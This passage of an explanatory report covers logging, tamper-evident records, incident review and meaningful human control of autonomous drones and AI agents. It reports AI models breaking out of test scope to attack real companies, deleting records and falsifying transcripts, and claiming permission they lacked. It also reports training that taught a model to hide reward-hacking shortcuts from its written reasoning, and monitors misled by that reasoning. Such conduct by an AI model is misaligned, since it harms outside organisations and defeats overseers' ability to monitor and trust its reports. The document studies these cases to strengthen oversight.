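| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if unchanged |

The exemption for existing systems is wide because it covers a whole design rather than individual copies. A company that sells one copy of a recruitment system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without adding the required logs.

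Duties for machinery may end up weaker. The new machinery rules must reflect Articles 12 and 19 but do not have to reflect Article 26, so a factory that uses a robot might have no duty to keep the robot's logs, even if the manufacturer does. For other products, the Commission can also limit Articles 12 and 19 where existing safety law protects people at least as well.

A six-month retention period for records can be too short. The European Union's AI Office, which supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, can order a company to retain data and can impose fines for up to five years after an infringement. But if nobody complains within six months, the company may already have lawfully deleted the evidence. Organisations should base the retention period on how long it takes to discover mistakes, and stop all deletion as soon as somebody reports one.

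Many of the systems that lose contact fall outside these rules, including weapons, cars and aircraft. So do agents that clear unused files, because these agents are not normally high-risk.

### Car and flight recorders

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that drive themselves in their lane while a driver stays ready to take over. Each car must have a data storage system that records when automated driving starts and ends, when the car signals the driver to take over, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry includes the reason, if any, and the date and time to the second. An investigator must also be able to tell which software version was running.

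The regulation sets no retention period in months. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest, and the manufacturer must document the memory's capacity. The data must stay readable after a serious crash, and the system must protect it against manipulation, which Article 12 of the AI Act does not mention.

These entries show whether the car or the driver was in control, but they would not explain a crash like Cruise's, in which the software misclassified the impact. An investigator needed the sensor data and the software's interpretation of it to find that error. Regulation 157 would not have applied anyway, since the taxi had no driver and the United States does not use UN vehicle regulations.

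Another device, the event data recorder, stores details such as speed and braking for about five seconds before a crash. Aircraft recorders cover far more:

| Record | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act logs | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | At least six months |
| Data storage under UN Regulation 157 | Changes of control, takeover requests, emergencies and collisions | Until newer entries replace it |
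| Car event data recorder | Speed, braking and similar details | About 5 seconds before a crash |
| Flight data recorder | Dozens to thousands of measurements, taken continuously | The last 25 hours |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Speech and other sounds | The last 2 or 25 hours |

Flight recorders have cases built to withstand 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. Because they record continuously, nobody has to guess in advance which events will matter. After an accident, independent investigators take charge of the recorders, so the airline does not decide what to disclose.

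Flight recorders can fail to preserve evidence. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, nobody switched off the voice recorder after the landing, and it recorded over the incident within two hours. Congress has since required recorders that hold 25 hours. In December 2024, both recorders on a Jeju Air jet stopped about four minutes before it crashed in South Korea. A recorder needs its own power supply and a strong case because whatever disables the machine may disable the recorder too.

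### How a hash chain reveals changes

A strong case does not protect a record from someone who can edit it. One way to reveal such edits is with a hash, a short code that software calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that have the same hash when a modern hash function is used.

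In a hash chain, software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

The storage agent that asked at night to delete 40 files might have a log with three entries. They are shown here with invented four-character hashes, though real hashes often have 64 characters.

| Entry | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 01:00, agent asks to delete 40 files | 0000 | 7c2e |
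| 2. 08:00, engineer approves | 7c2e | b91a |
| 3. 08:01, agent deletes 37 files and skips 3 that have changed | b91a | 4d07 |

If somebody later changes "approves" to "refuses" in the second entry, that entry's hash becomes e05b. The third entry still contains b91a, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

A careful forger would recalculate the second and third hashes too. The altered chain would then be consistent, but it would end in a different hash, perhaps 93fc. The forgery is detectable only if someone else has kept a copy of 4d07. The company should therefore regularly send the latest hash to a separate organisation, or at least to a computer that the log's administrators cannot change. Without an outside copy, someone could also cut off the end of the log undetected, because the first two entries form a valid chain without the third.

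A hash chain can show that an entry was changed later, but not that it was true when the software wrote it. If the agent asked to delete 400 files and recorded 40, the chain would preserve the wrong number. It also cannot show that the log is complete. An unrecorded deletion leaves no gap, even in a numbered log, because the software numbers only the entries it writes. To find one, a reviewer has to compare the log with an independent source, such as the storage server's own list of deleted files.

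A machine that has lost contact cannot send its latest hash to anyone. The cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a partial solution in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). The machine and a trusted computer start with the same secret key. The machine seals each entry with its current key, uses a hash function to calculate the next key from that one, and erases the old key. Someone who captures the machine gets only the current key and cannot calculate earlier keys from it, so they cannot forge earlier entries. The trusted computer can recreate every key from the first one and check each seal. The captor can still destroy the log or add false entries from then on.

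### Why a system should not control its own record

A system with access to its own log can damage the log without intending to deceive anyone. A cleanup agent might delete old logs to free up space. If developers reward an agent for work that looks successful, it may learn to leave failures out of its reports. An agent can also be wrong, as Replit's was when it told Lemkin that rollback was impossible.

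The recorder should therefore be a separate program that captures each action as it passes from the agent to the outside world. The agent can add comments but cannot change or delete the records. Qin and colleagues similarly argue that safety rules for robots are hard to audit when developers scatter them through an agent's prompts and control loops, and propose a separate layer that every action must pass through. Engineers can test this layer without changing the agent, and a recorder in it would capture actions that the agent did not report.

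Companies have a similar conflict of interest. Cruise had video of its taxi dragging the pedestrian, but its first crash report to federal regulators left the dragging out. In 2024 the company admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Automatically sending the regulator a copy of the video after any serious collision would have made the omission obvious.

### Forty minutes without a link

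During its 40 minutes without contact, the farm drone has to store its log on board. If it records 50 kilobytes a second, it collects

50 kilobytes × 2,400 seconds = 120,000 kilobytes = 120 megabytes

A 64-gigabyte memory card could hold almost 15 days of such records, so the drone has no reason to delete anything during the gap. But sending 120 megabytes, or 960,000 kilobits, over a link that carries 100 kilobits a second takes 2 hours 40 minutes.

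That assumes the drone sends nothing else. If it keeps flying, it still produces 50 kilobytes a second and the link carries only 12.5, so the backlog grows even though the link is working. If the drone cuts its live reports to 2.5 kilobytes a second and keeps the full version on board, the remaining 10 kilobytes a second can clear the backlog in 3 hours 20 minutes.

The operator needs some of this information within seconds, to decide whether the drone should carry on. A sensible order would be:

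| What the drone sends | Size | Time on the link |
|---|---|---|
| Position, battery level, current mode and next step | 1 kilobyte | 0.1 seconds |
| Number of log entries and latest hash | Under 0.1 kilobytes | Under 0.01 seconds |
| List of 200 actions, with any breach of limits marked | 20 kilobytes | 1.6 seconds |
| All data from the minute around each of two alarms | 6 megabytes | 8 minutes |
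| Everything else | 114 megabytes | 2 hours 32 minutes |

The system sends the hash early so that the operator can detect later changes to the log. If someone altered an entry during the next two and a half hours, the log would no longer match the hash when the rest arrived.

The drone's software determines what counts as an alarm, which is a weakness if the software caused the accident. A drone whose map omitted the footpath would report no alarm when it sprayed there. The operator should be able to request the full data from any minute, though each minute of data would take four minutes to send. If the drone is about to land, it can send the rest over a local network. At 50 megabits a second, all 120 megabytes take about 19 seconds.

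NASA's New Horizons probe worked on the same principle with a far slower link. It stored the observations it made of Pluto in July 2015 and sent selected ones first. The last of the data arrived in October 2016.

### When the machine is destroyed

An attack drone usually destroys its log when it hits its target. Other machines burn, sink or are taken by someone else. Operators have to plan for this before they lose contact, and the easiest part of the record to save is what existed before launch. They should keep their own copy of the software, the map, the limits and the name of the person who authorised the flight.

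Small messages can preserve some of what would otherwise be lost. A 100-byte report every second, giving the drone's position, mode and current target, would take up less than 1% of the farm drone's link. After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, searchers took almost two years to find its recorders. Until then, investigators depended heavily on 24 automatic maintenance messages the aircraft had sent by satellite in its last minutes. The messages showed that its airspeed readings disagreed, but not how the pilots had responded.

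A drone should keep sending reports even if it receives no reply. Jamming affects receivers, so a jammer beside the target may block commands to the drone without blocking the drone's signal to a pilot 10 kilometres away. A nearby aircraft could also receive the reports and carry them home. However, the enemy can use the drone's signal to find it.

If the memory might survive, the drone should encrypt it. With public-key encryption, the drone carries a key that locks the data, while the key that unlocks it stays at headquarters. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned what they did partly because the Russian drone's object-recognition software was unencrypted, so protecting an army's secrets can also leave less evidence about the deaths of civilians.

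When no record survives, the incident report should mark the missing minutes as unknown. Investigators can simulate the flight from the software and the last known position, but a simulation shows only what the drone could have done. An organisation that often loses records should restrict what its machines may do alone, since it cannot find out whether they stay within their limits.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

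Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, but a log of that reasoning may not show why an agent did something. The model generates this reasoning as text, just as it generates its final answer, and training can change what a model writes about its behaviour without changing the behaviour to match.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example. During training, a model can sometimes earn a reward through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

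Over the same period, features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, so someone who only searched for those terms would have thought the problem was shrinking.

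This was one small run, and Google did not release the model. But Google also examined a comparable run in which the process that gave rewards no longer had access to the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports the explanation that the penalty taught the model in the first run to stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

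Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. These models are now old, but Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on newer research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

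Models also differ in how much they can control what they write while they reason. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist. A model with more control could more easily leave something out of its written reasoning, although a high score does not show that it does.

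Some of a model's work may never appear in words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth". In general, this technique runs a model's internal calculations through the same layers several times, letting it do more before it writes the next word. A log of the words would not include those calculations.

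Written reasoning is still worth keeping. At the end of Google's run, the reasoning still mentioned almost two thirds of the model's shortcuts, and each mention gives a reviewer something specific to check. Reasoning that mentions no shortcut is much weaker evidence, because the model may have taken one and left it out. People's explanations have similar faults, as with the pilots who remembered warning signs that had never appeared.

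A better way to find out why an agent acted is to change one input and run it again in a copy of its environment. Suppose the storage agent deleted a folder called "old_contracts" and wrote that nobody had opened it for a year. An engineer restores the copy and renames the folder "contracts" without changing the dates. If the agent deletes the folder in 18 of 20 runs under the old name and in 3 of 20 under the new one, the name strongly influenced the decision, whatever reason the agent gave. She needs repeated runs because the model's choices are partly random. She also needs a log that contains the original inputs and software version.

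### Cost, privacy and secrecy

The cost of a log depends mainly on whether it includes raw sensor data. A vehicle that records 50 kilobytes a second continuously produces 4.3 gigabytes a day, or about 790 gigabytes in six months. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping six months of records costs about $16 a month. Raw video and laser scans at 50 megabytes a second would cost a thousand times as much. A reasonable compromise is to keep the compact record for the whole period and the raw data only for a few minutes around each alarm, human command or loss of contact. But a mistake that triggers none of these, such as spraying an unmapped footpath, would leave no pictures. Keeping all the raw data for a week before deleting most of it would give people some time to complain about such mistakes.

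More detailed records also contain more information about people. A delivery robot's camera films pedestrians, and an agent's log may contain customers' letters or passwords. A log of everything the PocketOS agent read would have contained a second copy of the access token it used. Software should remove passwords before it stores an entry. Replacing names or phone numbers with hashes gives little protection, because anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for a match.

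Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, which can make it hard to delete personal data. One solution is to encrypt each person's data under a separate key and build the chain from the encrypted data. When the law requires deletion, the company destroys that person's key. The chain still works, but nobody can read the data. A data protection authority might still want the encrypted copy deleted.

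Logs also record the people who supervise a system, including how long they spend on each decision. Pilots accepted microphones in the cockpit partly because the law restricts who may hear the recordings. In the United States, for example, accident investigators may publish a transcript but not the sound. Operators of drones and agents could have similar protection, with their records open to safety investigators but closed to managers who want to compare how quickly operators decide. The protection should not cover deliberate misconduct.

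Armies and companies have reasons to keep logs secret. A drone's log may show how its sensors recognise a tank, which would help an enemy disguise one. A government could keep the log itself and deposit only its latest hash each day with an independent body. The hash does not reveal the log's contents, but investigators who later see the log can use the hash to check that nobody has changed the entries it covers since it was deposited. They would still need the government's consent, or a court that can compel disclosure, to see the log.

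## Reviewing what the system did

When a system has been out of contact, a review of its log may be the first time anyone sees what it did. Some reviews start from a known accident. Others look for harm that nobody has noticed, so the reviewer has to decide which of thousands of actions to check.

### The steps of a review

After an accident, a reviewer can work through seven steps. For the farm drone that sprayed a footpath during its 40 minutes without a link, they might look like this:

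| Step | What the reviewer does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Secure the records | Copies the logs of the drone and the ground station | Someone flies the drone again, and new entries replace the old ones |
| 2. Rebuild the timeline | Merges the two logs after correcting the drone's clock | A guess fills a gap, and later readers take it for a fact |
| 3. Compare actions with the authorisation | Checks each action against the written limits | The reviewer relies on what the farmer must have meant |
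| 4. Replay the decision | Runs the same software with the footpath added to the map | The replay leaves out something that mattered on the day |
| 5. Interview the people | Questions the pilot and the map's author separately | Leading questions or fear of blame distort the answers |
| 6. Assign causes | Lists everything without which the accident would not have happened | The reviewer stops at the first cause, or at the nearest person |
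| 7. Change the limits | Requires a current map and a margin around paths | The new rule prevents only this accident, or causes another |

Stopping a software agent to prevent harm may destroy evidence. AI Investigations, a website with guidance on responding to AI incidents, therefore recommends revoking the agent's credentials first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and ending the program only as a last resort. Reviewers also need records of what people decided. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists among these records changes to the system's permissions, the safeguards that staff had documented and the routes for approval. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep an agent's activity logs and details of its tools, and give them to investigators on request.

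The model itself is also evidence. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then shut down and encrypted the main model involved. Outside investigators could not question it or rerun its decisions, according to a passage of their report quoted in the forum discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*.

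Those investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, also struggled with the timeline. OpenAI's transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them and had only 20 known times to check their method against, according to *The agents used better integrity primitives*. Their own report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), adds that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. A timeline should therefore separate measured times from estimates and show where the gaps are.

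The reviewer can decide what to examine next by comparing the drone's actions with its authorisation. If the footpath crosses field 7, the drone stayed within its limits, and the fault is in the limits or the map. If the footpath runs beside the field, the drone went outside its limits, and the reviewer should examine its navigation.

Interviews can change what people remember. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. The average estimate was 41 miles an hour when the question used the words "smashed into" and 34 when it used "hit". Reviewers should therefore ask open questions before they show anyone the log.

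Hindsight bias is the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who were told that Britain had won put it at 57%, even though he had asked everyone to judge only from the account.

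Experts can also let the outcome of a decision affect how they judge it. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in a set of real cases, after changing some of the outcomes. The share who called the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the patient's injury was permanent rather than temporary. An organisation can reduce this effect by giving some reviewers only what the operator knew at the time, and by mixing the case with similar ones that ended well.

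The remedy depends on which cause the reviewers identify. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring it. A filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough if the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to speed up the system, but a model that meant to escape monitoring will find a way round the filter. New limits need testing like any other change, because the standby order that followed the first Patriot shootdown helped to cause the second.

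### What a sample can find

When nobody has reported an accident, reviewers usually check a sample. If a share *p* of all actions is harmful and a reviewer checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one harmful action is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With one harmful action in 1,000, the chances are:

| Actions checked | Chance of finding at least one harmful action |
|---|---|
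| 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A reviewer who checks 500 actions will therefore probably find nothing harmful. A clean sample of 300 is still consistent with a harm rate of about 1%, as it was for the agent's 300 clean deletions. These figures also depend on the reviewer recognising every harmful action she sees. If she recognises only 65% of them, her chance of finding at least one among 500 actions falls from 39% to 28%.

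Random samples often miss very rare events. In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A random check of 500 runs would have had a 2% chance of including at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to check about 55,000.

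Risk-based selection helps reviewers find more harmful actions by directing checks to the actions more likely to be harmful. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, of which ten are harmful, and eight of those ten are among 200 deletions and outside messages. A reviewer with time for 500 checks would find an average of 0.5 harmful actions if she chose at random. If she checked all 200 deletions and outside messages and 300 other actions, she would find the eight and occasionally one of the remaining two.

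The 300 random checks still matter because they cover types of harm that nobody thought to put on the risky list. The selection should also include complaints, overrides, breaches of limits and everything the system did around a loss of contact.

AI reviewers can read far more than people can, but they also raise false alarms. If a system takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, a reviewer that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will report nine real problems and about 100 false ones. Only about 8% of the reports a person then has to check are real, so approval fatigue returns.

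An AI reviewer may also be too lenient. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing to analyse some 1,300 very long transcripts. One AI analyst described how an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face under an innocent description, but did not say plainly that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Most of the analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the attack. Using a model from another developer would reduce the risk of shared blind spots. Planted errors can also test an AI reviewer, as they test a human one.

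Automatic monitors also miss many problems that outsiders notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Operators therefore need to give strangers a way to complain, such as a phone number on the drone.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests. It began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It told the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

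In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Its model Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this search flagged and found no other case as serious, according to the assessment Anthropic published in September.

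In all four incidents, a model had to break into a machine in a made-up company and retrieve a piece of secret information. The instructions did not list which systems it was allowed to attack. They said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system and read one person's private information | It used up its processing budget |
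| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted records | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, then used a password leaked by one of them | The session timed out |
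| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target had shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner monitored the logs as they came in. The link worked throughout, so contact was lost through inattention. The early Opus 4.6 also tried to end its task when it found that the task had become impossible. Another configuration error made the command fail, and the model tried seven more times.

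In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that they believed it. In September it withdrew that judgment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. It now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection.

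After the incident, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in only 1% of its actions. The researchers also added signs that the internet was real and reran the moment when the model settled on its plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went on to act outside the test about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

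Opus 4.7 responded more to statements about permission than to evidence that the company was real. It acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays and in 67% when researchers added proof that the business was years old. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. Clear limits would probably have prevented much of this attack.

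However, limits written only in the instructions can lose their effect. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. If it had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Software that blocks forbidden connections does not weaken in this way. Giving the model a way to quit also helps. When the research model had a working command to end an impossible task without penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

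Replays also have limits, because they started in the middle of a long run and another model often simulated the responses from the outside world. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

Questioning the models was even less reliable. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when researchers said that its answer would stay private. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had permission, but when researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that it had none.

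Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it thinks that leaving out some training exercises, in which models learn to accept failure, probably contributed. It also could not determine whether the model had recognised, without saying so, that the internet was real, because its tools for examining a model's internal calculations gave only weak evidence. The fourth incident has had only a preliminary assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (2026) interprets all four incidents as a fault in the supply chain for tests, since the same partner built the tests. That fault was necessary for the break-ins, but it does not explain why models behaved so differently in a later simulation, where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%.

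The review also found that one of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. An AI reviewer should therefore judge the actions before it sees the explanation.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Iranian officials say it killed more than 175 children and teachers. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children died, a figure the Ukrainian magazine Focus repeats.

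The US military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members who had taken part. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that a related review of the intelligence was delayed. In July, more than two dozen senators demanded the findings within a week, and the Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. EconoTimes reported on 23 October that the findings were still unpublished.

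Almost everything else about the cause comes from press accounts that cite unnamed officials. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) cites a March Reuters report that an initial inquiry had found American forces likely responsible, apparently after using out-of-date intelligence. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." The head of US Central Command, which directed the war, told Congress that the school was on an active missile base. Archived pages from the school's website place the school beside a Revolutionary Guard compound.

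In September the Chinese broadcaster CCTV relayed a more detailed American report. Satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven, the military's AI system for handling battlefield intelligence, to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

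If this account is right, staff relied on a check that the supplier did not think it was providing. Reviewers could test this by comparing the contract and training material with staff interviews. The role of AI in the final decision is also unresolved. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made that decision, but his belief is not evidence that one did.

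None of these accounts describes a lost link. The reported mistake happened while people were preparing the target, when they could still have checked the data and changed the decision. The Pentagon may have corrected its procedures since then, but outsiders cannot tell while the findings remain secret.

### Who investigates and who publishes

The Pentagon and Anthropic both investigated themselves, and each decided what to publish. Anthropic published a great deal, including one almost complete transcript and a verdict that reflected badly on its models. But it also chose the methods, wrote the summary and had a product to protect. Two other arrangements give outsiders a larger role:

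| | Operator reviewing itself | Independent accident board | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Anthropic, the Pentagon | US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |
| Access to evidence | Potentially everything | Legal power to demand it | Whatever the company agrees to share |
| Who sets the scope | The operator | The board | The company, or both by agreement |
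| Who can hold back findings | The operator | The board, within the law | The company, through redactions |
| Main weakness | Conflict of interest | Often takes a year or more | Depends on being invited back |

The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI set the questions, and the investigators could examine mainly the period from 7 to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. They accepted no fee, but OpenAI supplied the AI processing for free and could remove any non-public information from the report. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. They also admitted that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their editing.

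Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the embedded investigators' analysis ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own. Critics in the forum discussion said the investigation was not truly independent because OpenAI controlled access and redactions, and one called for access like the NTSB's. They describe the limits fairly, but the investigators still worked inside OpenAI within weeks of the attack, while the company's own inquiry was continuing.

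METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least check the company's work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR's list of updates up to early November contains no report on these incidents, but it also omits METR's published report on OpenAI.

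An outside investigator can start only if someone reports the incident. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" involves actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, and the deadline for reporting one ranges from 2 to 15 days. California also requires developers to report a model that deceives them in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody was harmed. Anthropic found no injuries and no attempt to conceal anything in its four cases, so the cases probably would not have met California's definition. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses, which other high-risk industries routinely use as warnings.

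### Whether later review is oversight

Operators sometimes say a system is under human oversight because someone reviews its actions afterwards. Such a review can be useful in four ways, each with its own conditions.

A review can lead to repair if someone finds the harm in time. The companies that Claude broke into learned of the break-ins only through Anthropic's review, and could then start securing their systems. A review can also teach the operator what to change, if the diagnosis is right. It can deter carelessness, but only among people who expect to be found out and face consequences. An AI model has no licence or salary to lose, and Google's training run suggested that penalising what reviewers can see may teach a model to stop mentioning it. A review can also supply evidence for assigning blame.

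Reviewing actions afterward doesn't prevent the first harm. Suppose a fault makes an agent take one harmful action a day among 1,000 actions. A reviewer who checks 100 of them at random every evening has a 10% chance each day of seeing the harmful one, so on average it will have happened ten times by the time she finds it. That average falls to two if she checks 500 actions a day, and to one if she checks all 1,000.

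The best argument for calling review a form of oversight is that people in large organisations rarely control single actions. A manager reads some of the letters her staff send, corrects mistakes and changes the instructions, without approving every letter. Similarly, people can review what a system did during one period without contact and revise the limits they authorise for the next. Baum and Laux's "anticipatory" control depends on these revisions.

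That argument holds if the reviewer can change the limits before the system acts again, and if people can repair or tolerate the first mistake. A storage agent that moves files to a holding folder meets both conditions when an engineer checks its work every morning. An agent that runs for months before anyone opens the log fails the first condition, and an attack drone fails the second, because reviewing one strike can protect only the people whom later flights would have endangered.

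## Judging whether control was real and who is responsible

A review can establish what a system did and who was supposed to be in charge. A judge, an inquiry or an employer then has to decide whether that person really controlled the system and who is responsible for the harm. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed tests for this, which a judge can turn into questions about the evidence.

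### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners used it for the principle that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use force and morally responsible for them. They did not define it precisely, so *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions that a system must meet.

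**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. Suppose a commander wants no attack if children are present. A drone tracks that reason if it would hold its fire when children are there and attack when they are not. One correct decision does not prove tracking, because the drone may have been right by accident. In one of the paper's examples, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

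**Tracing** requires that at least one person who designed, programmed, deployed or operated the system underst(s) what it can do and what its use may cause. That person must also understand that others may justly hold them responsible for it. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving.

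Neither condition requires a live link. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can control a system from far away or by decisions made much earlier. A commander who launches a drone into a jammed area could keep meaningful control of it if the drone reliably followed her reasons and she understood its limits. They doubt that commanders can currently meet this standard. A commander would have to know how accurate the weapon is, whether it can obey the law of war in that place, whether her staff could deactivate it at once and whether the enemy could tamper with it.

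### Conditions for an effective supervisor

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the individual supervisor. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that a supervisor is effective only if she has four things:

- **Causal power.** She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
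- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** She can decide what to do and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, and no conflicting interest stops her from trying.

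In their view, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and one who also has fitting intentions is an effective supervisor.

The two theories disagree about whether someone with bad intentions can have meaningful control. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that she has meaningful control, because the weapon does what she wants and she understands the consequences. Sterz and colleagues would call her oversight ineffective, and because they treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, the disagreement is substantive. The first answer is more useful to a court deciding whom to blame, but a regulator deciding whether supervision makes a system safe enough needs the second.

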